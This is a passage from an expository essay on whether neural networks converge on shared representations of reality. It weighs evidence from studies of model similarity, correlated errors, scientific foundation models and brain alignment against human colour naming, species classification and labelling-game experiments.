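Some networks may have no cleanly separated parts for a tool to find. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley suggest that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one thing in several disconnected places, for instance by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when adjusting the mouth also distorts the eyes.

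Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and software bred variations of the networks behind them. The researchers then used the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, to make other networks draw the same pictures. Every neuron has a value at each pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron as a picture and inspect the whole network.

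The bred and trained networks drew practically the same pictures, but they worked very differently inside. In the network bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made little sense.

The experiment shows that networks can behave identically and still differ inside, but it is weak evidence about large models, for which Kumar and colleagues offer their idea only as a hypothesis. Each network had to draw only one picture, so it lacked the pressure from many tasks that Huh and colleagues rely on. Having to draw skulls with open and closed mouths would have favoured representing the jaw separately. Ordinary training also produced the orderly curve detectors and the circles for modular addition, so it does not always produce disorganised representations.

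The networks being compared also differed in several ways at once. The bred networks developed through a long series of other pictures, without a fixed target, and people chose which ones survived. They may have favoured networks whose variations looked meaningful, in which case some of the order came from human taste. A platonist can reply that this taste was well founded, since real jaws do move independently of the rest of the skull.

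## Whether agreement comes from the world or from a shared source

Like the order inside the skull networks, agreement between networks can have more than one source. Suppose two thermometers in the greenhouse both show 20 degrees. The air may be at 20 degrees. But the two displays may share one sensor, the factory may have set both thermometers three degrees too high, or a gardener may have hung both in the same patch of sunlight.

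Networks could likewise agree because of the world, or because of something else they have in common. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Source of the agreement | In the greenhouse | Result that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The temperature of the air | Networks still agree when their data, designs and instruments all differ |
| Shared training data | One sensor for two displays | Networks of different designs agree if they share data, and networks of one design disagree if they don't |
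| Shared architecture and objective | The factory's error | Networks of one design agree whatever their data, perhaps even before training |
| Shared human instruments and categories | The patch of sunlight | Networks agree across designs and datasets until the data come from very different instruments or scales |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A network learns about the world only through data, so two networks trained on the same cat photographs may agree both because they share the photographs and because the photographs show cats. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary one thing the networks share while keeping the others fixed.

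### Before any training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded each model's internal vectors at the end of each question, before it began to answer. One test also included untrained copies of the models, with random weights. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The neighbour score was also higher for untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the resemblance between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less alike.

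Untrained networks with random weights can agree because they all receive the same words. In a simplified picture, each network gives every word its own random vector of length 1 and represents a question by the average of its words' vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two averages depends mainly on how many words the questions share. Two ten-word questions with four words in common get about $4/100 = 0.04$, and two with none in common get about zero. Every such network gives roughly these values, so they agree about which questions share words.

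This is a good reason not to take a high score between two language models as evidence of learning. But trained networks may still agree for a different reason than untrained ones. Two blank sheets of paper are more alike than two portraits of one person, but only the portraits are alike because of the person. Shared words also poorly explain agreement between a network given images and one given captions, since the two have no words in common.

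### Alike on the problems they fail

Usama and Chang also sorted the problems by how many of 14 models solved them. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hardest problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easiest, which at least ten solved. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters left the gap almost unchanged. Usama and Chang think Huh and colleagues' view predicts the opposite, with the most agreement where models represent the world successfully.

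The pattern was clear for science and common misconceptions, almost absent for everyday situations, and reversed for mathematics, where hard problems scored 0.76 and easy ones 0.89. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct procedures, so models that succeed have to work alike. They think that on hard problems in other subjects, models spread their attention thinly over the whole question, which leaves less room for them to differ. They found a moderate correlation between spread-out attention and difficulty, but didn't test whether one causes the other. They also came up with the explanation for mathematics after seeing the result.

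The prediction they attribute to Huh and colleagues is also debatable. The vectors come from before the models answer, so they may mostly show how the models read the question. Models could read a question alike and accurately without being able to solve it, just as a person can understand a question and still get it wrong.

The numbers depend a good deal on the measure. Usama and Chang do not correct CKA for chance. By the earlier formula for independent random numbers, $d/(n+d)$, networks with 3,000 entries per vector would score 0.79 by chance on all 800 problems, 0.94 on the 201 hardest and 0.93 on the 224 easiest. Real networks have a lower chance level, but its rise on smaller sets could help explain why the scores for hard and easy problems are both so far above the 0.612 for the whole set. It can't easily explain the gap between the hard and easy scores, because the formula gives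 nearly the same chance level for both.

The neighbour score is less open to this problem, and it too was higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584 on easy ones. However, the paper gives the same figures for five neighbours in one place and for ten in another, so at least one of those neighbour counts is probably a mistake. The later layers show a larger discrepancy. Usama and Chang report that agreement falls from 0.875 to 0.274 once a model begins to settle on an answer, but another of their analyses gives 0.917 for deep layers. Outside mathematics, the finding that agreement is higher on hard problems seems fairly secure, but the size of the difference does not.

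### Choosing the same wrong answer

When two models both answer a question correctly, the truth is enough to explain why they agree, but shared mistakes need another explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Among 349 models on a second set, where most questions had nine wrong options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

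Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more mistakes, as we would expect if shared data and shared design lead to agreement. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the group of 71, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often if both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy than if both were average. Coming from the same company added only about two points.

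It is tempting to conclude that this agreement has nothing to do with the world, but some wrong answers are more attractive than others. A model that does not know the capital of Australia is more likely to choose Sydney than Perth or Darwin. Suppose 75 per cent of wrong answers go to the most attractive option, 15 per cent to the next and 10 per cent to the last. Two models that err independently will then agree with probability

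$$0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.60,$$

which is the figure for the group of 71. Sydney is attractive partly because it really is the largest city in Australia and partly because people often make the same mistake in writing. So a shared error can come from a fact about the world as well as from human text.

Answer keys can also contain mistakes. If the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, two models that know the right answers will both be marked wrong on those three, and they will agree every time. Those three questions are a small share of the errors for a model marked wrong on 40, but more than a third for one marked wrong on 8. Agreement on errors could therefore rise with accuracy partly because the models are giving the same correct answers and being marked wrong.

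These possibilities don't explain every case. When Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Agreement that close seems much more likely to come from a shared source than from two models independently choosing the same attractive options.

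Mistaking agreement for truth can also distort model evaluations. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the one used as the key, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models allow a test that relies less on everyday photographs and captions. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive the positions of atoms in space, while others receive a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol, which lists the carbon and oxygen atoms in order and leaves the hydrogen implicit.

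The text-based and position-based models represented small molecules more similarly than the best pairs of vision and language models represented images and captions. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were almost twice as similar as the small-molecule models. One reason for the small-molecule result is that the molecules were all near their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds nearly determined where the atoms were. The two kinds of input therefore contained much the same information, and Huh and colleagues' argument works best when that is true.

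Edamadaka and colleagues also separated the effect of the training data from that of the model's design. On materials similar to those in training, the data mattered more. For example, eSEN models were more like models of another design, EqV2, trained on the same collection than like eSEN models trained on a different one. On large molecules unlike the training materials, models clustered by design instead. Nearly all of them made poor predictions about these molecules and represented much the same limited information about them, so they agreed closely by a global measure even though they had missed what mattered.

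The training objective also affected how closely the networks resembled each other. One version of a network called Orb V3 calculates forces from its predicted energy, and its training penalized it for breaking rotational symmetry. It closely resembled networks with the symmetry built in. A version that predicts forces directly and was trained without the penalty resembled them only weakly.

The result that best supports the platonist view is that more accurate models of materials more closely resembled the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Shared training data could explain part of this trend. UMA was trained on the collection that the test materials came from, and other models trained on that collection would probably both predict those materials well and resemble UMA. But Edamadaka and colleagues also found the trend within single model families, including among models of different sizes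 trained on the same data. Shared data cannot fully explain the trend there, although those models also share a design.

MACE-OFF was the one clear exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them unlike the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it is stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist. They point out that Orb V3 does much better on a more varied set of molecules. But most of the materials models trained on energies calculated with PBE, a widely used approximation to quantum mechanics, whereas MACE-OFF's training data used another kind of approximation. If PBE has systematic errors, models trained on it can converge on those errors along with the physics.

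### The same galaxies in images and spectra

Astronomical data contain less human influence, since the light from a galaxy does not depend on how anyone describes it. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave data on galaxies to eleven families of models with roughly 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Most of the models had been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers gave them no further training. The data included visible-light images from the ground, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record the amount of light at each wavelength rather than a picture.

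Borrell and colleagues first used linear probes to estimate three properties of 45,000 galaxies from the models' internal numbers: redshift (an indication of distance), stellar mass, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation between size and accuracy of 0.51 for infrared images and 0.59 for visible-light ones. They then compared the models with one another, using measures corrected for chance. Models that encoded the physics better also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours, even when one model received images and the other spectra. CKA showed no such trend.

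The stars, gas and dust in galaxies, rather than captions, can explain why an image model and a spectrum model put the same galaxies near each other. This is some of the better evidence that agreement comes from the world. However, the models had a good deal in common, since nearly all the image models had learned from everyday photographs, and the three properties came from fitting astronomers' models of galaxies to measurements.

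Telescopes can also put patterns into the data. They miss faint objects, so the distant galaxies in a survey tend to be the bright, massive ones. Two networks could both learn that distant galaxies are massive, which would be true of the survey but not of the universe. Borrell and colleagues found that the models reflected such selection effects as well as astrophysics.

A shared source can even reduce agreement with models in general. In the DINOv3 family, the smaller networks learn by imitating a fixed teacher network. The larger students were more like the teacher but less like the average of all the models.

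### Brains

Brains are built very differently from language models and aren't trained on the internet. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most used weighted sums of a model's internal numbers to predict brain activity, and scored the model by the correlation between predicted and measured activity. Several found that larger models predicted brain activity better, and one reported that the scores rose with the logarithm of a model's size.

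But a larger model usually has longer vectors, which give the prediction more numbers to work with whether or not the model has learned anything. In one study in the review, Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width and design. Once they allowed for width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another study, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions.

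López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole supports convergence between models and brains, though they acknowledge that neither model size nor skill at predicting words fully explains it. The comparison with untrained models seems a more serious problem than their conclusion suggests, because it casts doubt on the trend with size that the hypothesis predicts. Even a well-established resemblance would have an obvious shared source, since language models learn from text that human brains produced.

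### The human-scale world

People also built the telescopes and the brain scanners. Some critics of the convergence hypotheses therefore argue that networks are converging on the human-scale world as humans measure it. Ordinary cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes detect, and microphones record roughly the frequencies that human ears hear. People decide what to photograph, what to write about and what to keep. Dogs and chairs are common in both photographs and captions, so one would expect networks trained on either to agree about them. On this view, networks trained only on simulations of quantum particles, or only on maps of the cosmos, might settle on very different concepts.

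These critics also question Wentworth's favourite example, the gas whose temperature and energy summarise what any observer could use. They point out that physicists have to make choices to get from atoms to thermodynamics. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is

$$S = k \ln W,$$

where $k$ is a constant and $W$ is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the large-scale description of the gas. In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. Physicists therefore divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells. Each atom has three coordinates for position and three for momentum, so halving the width of the cells in every direction multiplies $W$ by $2^{6N}$ for $N$ atoms. It adds $6Nk\ln 2$ to the entropy although nothing in the gas has changed.

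This choice does little to weaken the platonist's case, because the extra amount is the same for every state of the gas and cancels when one compares two states. Those comparisons are what predict the flow of heat. The choice of variables is a bigger problem. Suppose a partition separates two halves of a box, each containing $N$ atoms of a different isotope of argon. Removing the partition raises the entropy by $2Nk\ln 2$ if a physicist treats the isotopes as different, but doesn't raise it if the physicist treats them as the same. Only someone with a membrane that lets just one isotope through can get useful work out of the mixing. The right value therefore depends on which differences an investigator can measure and use, though once those are settled, the value is no longer a matter of choice.

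The critics argue that physics consists of theories for different scales that do not fit together smoothly. Ray optics, for instance, treats light as travelling along lines and predicts infinite brightness where the rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness there, with fine fringes around it. Physicists need ideas from both theories to understand the fringes. If physics is a patchwork, training on data from every scale might produce a patchwork of representations. A platonist can reply that wave optics correctly predicts both the bright lines and the fringes, so needing two sets of ideas to understand a pattern doesn't mean that there are two realities behind it.

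Another reply is that broader data should widen agreement. A network trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would have to represent whatever these have in common, and the quirks of any one instrument would matter less. Critics answer that people designed all the instruments, so the pooled data would still show only the world as people measure it.

People build the instruments that collect the data, but this alone doesn't show that agreement between learning systems comes from people. Infrared telescopes work differently from human eyes, and their readings often surprise the people who built them. If no possible dataset would count as independent enough, then the claim that agreement comes from human instruments can't be tested. It is more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree. Images and spectra of the same galaxies are more independent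 than photographs and their captions, so they are a better test.

Results from the scientific models modestly support the hope that broader training data will help. UMA, which the other materials models increasingly resembled, had trained on five datasets covering both materials and molecules. Most models failed on unfamiliar molecules, which suggests that a representation learned in one domain doesn't automatically extend to another.

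### Dragons and dim horses

Some philosophers object that even very wide agreement would not show that networks represent reality. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks trained on different languages, images and sounds share a common structure, but deny that this structure must represent reality at its most fundamental level. English and Portuguese networks both place their word for dragons near their words for serpents and monsters, and image networks do much the same with pictures, although there are no dragons. Words such as "if" and "the" also have a place in the structure, but apparently don't refer to anything. Other words, such as "warm" and "cool", may describe people's reactions more than the world, since the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in warm water and warm to a hand that has been in cold.

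Ramidi and Scharp prefer to explain the agreement by human experience. Hikers find trails on mountains, so they write about and photograph the two together. Networks then learn the same pattern from the text and the pictures. The world still plays a large part in this explanation, because hikers would write differently if mountains had no trails.

A platonist about learning can therefore accept most of the criticism. Mountains and trails are not fundamental, but a network can still represent them accurately. Ramidi and Scharp argue only against the claim that the shared structure is fundamental, which they distinguish from the claim that it is accurate. The dragons are still a problem for anyone who infers accuracy from agreement alone, because networks can agree about dragons for the same reasons they agree about dogs.

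Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask what makes an internal state represent dogs in the first place. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a state becomes active when a system sees a dog and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and be in error about the horse, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and be correct both times. Two networks with this state would match perfectly either way, so comparing them cannot show which of these it represents.

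Many philosophers answer that a state's content depends on its function. On one influential theory, a state represents whatever evolution selected it to respond to. Artificial networks have no such history, but Nicholas Shea argues that functions can also arise through learning. If training rewarded a system for using a state to find dogs, the state is about dogs, and its response to a horse is a mistake. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how later parts of a network use a state. Without such evidence, they think, similarity between networks supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

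Usama and Chang ran roughly this kind of test. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5 per cent of the models' answers changed, though just five problems were suitable for that test. On a larger set, 5.5 per cent changed. The test suggests that the models shared a little information about whether they would succeed but hardly used it, although they may use it in a form that a linear probe misses.

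## Whether human categories converge

If human experience explains why neural networks agree, it matters how far people agree with one another. People in distant societies learn to sort colours, animals and plants independently of one another, so researchers can compare their categories much as they compare separately trained networks.

Colour is the best-studied case. The spectrum is continuous, with no physical boundary between green and blue. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay nevertheless proposed that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same eleven categories, which English calls black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. Critics considered the evidence weak. It covered twenty languages, mostly those of industrial societies, and for most of them Berlin and Kay had interviewed only one speaker, in the San Francisco area, who also knew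 English.

### 330 colour chips

To address these complaints, the World Color Survey studied 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrial societies. Fieldworkers asked an average of 24 speakers of each language to name the colour of each of 330 chips. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white.

Colour vocabularies differ a good deal between languages. Most languages have one word for both green and blue. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one word for most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another that covers parts of green, yellow and orange. These differences affect memory. Berinmo speakers are better at telling remembered colours apart when a boundary between Berinmo colour words separates them, but a boundary between English colour words does not help. English speakers show the reverse pattern.

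Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, tested whether colour words from different languages cluster around the same colours. They used a statistical test because people looking at a chart often see clusters among randomly scattered points. They found the centre of each colour word in a space where distance reflects how different two colours look, then added up the distances from each word to the nearest word in every other language. Next, they rotated each language's words around the colour circle by a random amount, which kept the spacing within the language but could move its "red" to green. The total distance was larger in all 1,000 of these shuffles than in the real data. The colour chips at the centres of the eleven English words were also the centres of other people's colour words about two and a half times as often as the remaining chips were.

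This is a statistical tendency, and some communities hardly fit it. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many color chips unnamed and agreed on names for few of the rest. Yet the way individual speakers used their words showed an early form of the familiar categories.

### The bumps in colour space

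Human colour space is irregular. The most vivid reds and yellows stick out further than the most vivid blues and greens, partly because two of the eye's three kinds of colour receptor respond to overlapping ranges of medium and long wavelengths. If all colours lay on a perfect sphere instead, rotating any good division of it would give another just as good, so languages would have no reason to settle on the same one.

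Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, used these bumps to explain the clustering. A good set of categories, they proposed, puts similar colours together and keeps dissimilar ones apart. They gave two chips at distance $d$ a similarity of $e^{-0.001d^2}$ and scored a division $P$ of the chips by

$$W(P) = \sum_{\text{same category}} \text{sim}(x,y) + \sum_{\text{different categories}} \big(1-\text{sim}(x,y)\big).$$

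Two chips at a distance of 10 have a similarity of 0.90, so they add 0.90 to the score if they share a category and 0.10 if they do not. Two chips at a distance of 50 add 0.08 if they share one and 0.92 if they do not. A computer began with random divisions and kept moving chips to whichever category raised the score most. Its best divisions into three, four, five and six categories closely resembled those of real languages.

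Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, repeated the search and got similar results. With three categories, though, their program often produced a yellow-green category where languages have red, and these solutions scored only slightly lower. With eleven, it produced no category for red and added cyan and teal, for which French, their comparison language, has no basic words. They concluded that other factors begin to influence color categories as vocabularies grow.

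Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, replaced the number of words with a finer measure of cost. A speaker has an impression of a colour, $M$, and says a word, $W$, from which a listener tries to work out the colour itself, $U$. The most efficient vocabulary minimises

$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U).$$

The first term is the number of bits the vocabulary uses to record the speaker's impressions, and the second is how much the listener learns from the words. $\beta$ sets the weight given to accuracy. If all 330 chips come up equally often, a language with one word uses no bits, and the listener learns nothing. Six words that each cover an equal share of the chips use $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, and a separate word for every chip uses about 8.4.

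All the languages they analysed came close to the theoretical limit, with $\beta$ just above 1. To test whether almost any sensible vocabulary would do as well, Zaslavsky and colleagues rotated each language's categories through the other 39 hue positions, and 93 per cent of the languages did better than all of their rotated versions. The model also predicts that people will disagree about names where a new category is about to emerge, as they often do. However, it gets the simplest vocabularies wrong, predicting an early word for yellow, while languages with very few colour words have black, white and red. The choice of chips may be partly responsible, since the survey used each hue at its most vivid, and vivid yellows lie far out in colour space. Jraissati and Douven (2018), in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space*, complain more generally that researchers know little about how people name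 duller colours.

### What people need to say

The efficiency of a colour vocabulary also depends on how often people talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated these frequencies from the naming data and tested the estimate on languages they had left out. When they assumed that people talk about every colour equally often, the mismatch between predicted and real vocabularies roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

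More direct evidence about needs is harder to interpret. Ratnasingam, Piantadosi and colleagues showed in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* that all the surveyed languages communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and argued that people more often need to talk about warm-coloured things. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) replies that the shape of colour space alone could explain this difference, but finds other signs of communicative need in the same data. In a simpler example, *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* reports that languages with a single word for snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer places.

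These findings support neither extreme in the dispute over patterns. Real colour vocabularies have an advantage over rotated ones, so colour categories are not arbitrary conventions. But the bumps that create this advantage come from human eyes. A bee, which sees ultraviolet but not red, would have bumps elsewhere and could divide the same flowers just as efficiently in another way. So a language model that recovers the human layout of colours from text has learned at least as much about people as about light.

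Artificial learners can reach similar vocabularies too. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) describes neural networks that learned colour words from an earlier generation and then used them to communicate. The networks developed efficient systems that resembled human ones, whereas learning or communication alone gave less clear results. But the measure of efficiency is based on how colours look to people, so the experiment does not show what learners with different senses would do.

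### Babies and monkeys

Human vision might be enough to fix color categories without language. Alice Skelton and colleagues repeatedly showed babies of four to six months one hue, then showed them a new one (Medical Xpress, 2017). The babies' reactions suggested that they divide hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which roughly matches common divisions in the world's languages.

Macaque monkeys are a useful comparison because their colour receptors are much like ours and they have no language. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2025) found no colour categories that the monkeys shared, although one monkey seemed to have a category of its own. Members of the same laboratory trained two monkeys over nine years to associate colours with shapes, and Feibes, Loggia and colleagues report in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term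 engagement* that these monkeys did acquire categories. Two animals is a very small sample, but the result suggests that colour categories form when something depends on colour.

Babies and macaques have similar receptors but produced different results, which is hard to explain if eyes alone produce the categories. Human brains may differ from macaque brains in some relevant way, or the two tests may measure different things.

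### Birds and beans

Animals and plants are a more promising case for a platonist than colors, because there are gaps between kinds. Green shades continuously into blue, but no forest contains every intermediate form between an owl and a parrot. The biologist Ernst Mayr lived with Papuan hunters in the mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s and found that they had 136 names for the 137 species of bird he could distinguish, using a single name only for two drab warblers. Mayr had trained in German museums and the hunters had learned in the forest, so shared teaching cannot explain the match.

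Agreement is weaker beyond conspicuous local species. The Kalam, also of New Guinea, group most birds with bats and put the cassowary, a large flightless bird, in its own category. Tzeltal farmers in Mexico name many varieties within a single species of bean, but use one name for several wild species that matter less to them. English speakers group oaks with pines as trees, although oaks are more closely related to daisies than to pines. Folk categories therefore follow real differences between organisms, but which differences people name depends partly on how they use the organisms.

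Dupré used cases like these to support a position he called promiscuous realism. He argues that, of the many ways to sort organisms, several can be equally real because each picks out similarities that matter for some legitimate purpose. A carpenter's category of cedar includes trees from different families whose wood is alike. A botanist separates those trees by ancestry, and both classifications capture real similarities. The view resembles Dennett's claim that the same data can contain several real patterns.

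The philosopher Robert Wilson (1996) objected in *Promiscuous Realism* that disputes among biologists don't establish so much variety, because a single conception of species might combine their different criteria. Dupré (1996) granted in a reply with the same title that biologists might yet agree on one conception, but thought the evidence against it was stronger than Wilson allowed.

Richard Boyd gave realists another way to handle untidy categories. On his account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some cause keeps them together. Tigers usually have stripes and four legs, and they usually eat meat. A white tiger with three legs is still a tiger, so none of these properties is essential. But breeding, inheritance and similar development keep producing animals with most of them, so someone who has seen a few tigers can predict a good deal about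 the next one, whereas white things have little in common besides being white.

Boyd's test rules out many arbitrary groupings, but it sometimes leaves more than one. The cedars also share properties of their wood for causal reasons. Carl Craver pointed out in 2009 that investigators also have to decide where one causal mechanism ends and another begins, and that their interests may affect the decision. Magnus, in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*, makes this dependence explicit by treating a category as natural for a particular domain of inquiry. People choose the domain, but choosing it doesn't guarantee that a category will help to predict or explain anything in it.

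### How many birds of paradise?

Mayr and the hunters agreed about the birds of one area, where different species live together without interbreeding. Species boundaries are less clear between populations that live in different places. Suppose the males on one mountain have red plumes and those on the next have orange ones, and the two populations never meet in the wild but interbreed readily in an aviary.

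Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that can interbreed in nature and do not interbreed with others. He would probably have counted these birds as one species. Under a rival definition, a species is the smallest group with a common ancestry and a distinguishing trait, so these birds are two species. Joel Cracraft applied the rival definition to the real birds of paradise in 1992 and counted about 90 species, compared with about 40 under Mayr's.

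Cracraft and a follower of Mayr could agree on all the facts about the birds' plumage, genes and mating and still count different numbers of species, so complete genomes for every bird would not settle their disagreement. The greenhouse case is different, because the line and the wave predict different temperatures and a fifth reading could rule one of them out. Mayr's definition gives no answer for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing.

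A conservation agency that adopts the definition with the longer list of species will classify more species as endangered, because more of those on the list will have small populations. Someone studying how populations stop interbreeding has a reason to prefer Mayr's definition, while someone reconstructing a group's history may prefer the other.

Kevin de Queiroz has proposed a way to reconcile the definitions. He defines a species as a lineage that evolves separately from others, and argues that the rival definitions describe changes that happen at different times as lineages separate. For example, plumage may diverge long before the ability to interbreed disappears. The platonist can therefore point to one process behind all the definitions. But the process is gradual, so biologists still have to decide how much separation is enough to count lineages as different species.

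### Crabs, bunnies and sumo wrestlers

People can also come to agree on how to categorize things that have no gaps between them. For *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) created 1,500 strange shapes, each blending smoothly into the next. They recruited 1,480 Americans online to play a labeling game in pairs or in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50. In each round, the computer matched two members of a group and showed both the same three shapes. One player typed a label of up to six characters for a highlighted shape, and the other used the label to try to pick that shape. They earned ten cents each if the choice was right and lost a cent if it was wrong.

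After at least 100 rounds, different pairs shared only 6 per cent of their labels. Groups of 50, which never had contact with one another, shared 50 per cent. (If one group uses "crab", "bunny" and "boat" and another uses "crab", "bunny" and "cloud", they share two labels out of four, or 50 per cent.) The large groups also divided the shapes in similar ways. Many social scientists had expected larger groups to be less alike, since a larger group introduces more labels and so has more possible outcomes.

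Guilbeault and colleagues explain the result by how often people independently think of each label. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occur to many people, while most occur to hardly anyone. In their model, a label tends to spread once about a quarter of the group has introduced it. In a pair, one person is half the group, so even an unusual label passes the threshold as soon as one person introduces it.

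Suppose 40 per cent of people would think of "crab" and 2 per cent would think of "sumo". In a group of 50, a quarter means at least 13 people. The chance that 13 or more think of "crab" is

$$\sum_{j=13}^{50}\binom{50}{j}\,0.4^{\,j}\,0.6^{\,50-j} \approx 0.99,$$

while the corresponding chance for "sumo" is less than one in a billion. Large groups therefore nearly always start with the same few candidates, for the same reason that large opinion polls of one population give similar results.

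To test whether "crab" wins because it describes the shapes best, the researchers ran six more games with 24 players and told about nine of them to promote rare labels. "Sumo" beat "crab" every time, and the players adopted the promoted labels for every region of the shapes. "Crab" also often failed to catch on when someone suggested it in a pair. So a label's success depended heavily on how many people were already using it, whether or not it suited the shapes better.

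This kind of convergence need not reflect any structure in what people are sorting. The shapes had no natural boundaries, and the large groups agreed about them because their members already had similar associations. All the players lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Groups from societies without crabs or sumo wrestlers might also have converged, but on different categories. The design also varied group size and number of partners together, since players in a pair always had the same partner while players in a large group had many. Giving pairs more rounds, however, only entrenched the differences between them.

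Limor Raviv and colleagues had found a related effect in 2019. They asked groups of four or eight people to invent words for moving shapes, and the larger groups developed systematic languages faster and more consistently. This is only partial support, because the researchers measured how regular each language was, not whether separate groups chose the same categories.

Baronchelli has since seen similar behaviour in language models. In 2025 he, Ariel Flint Ashery and Luca Maria Aiello had groups of models play a game in which pairs earned points for choosing the same name. The names were arbitrary, so none was more correct than another. Whole groups still settled on one name without central direction, and they could collectively favour a particular name even when the individual models had shown no preference for it. A small minority committed to a different name could also switch the group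 to it.
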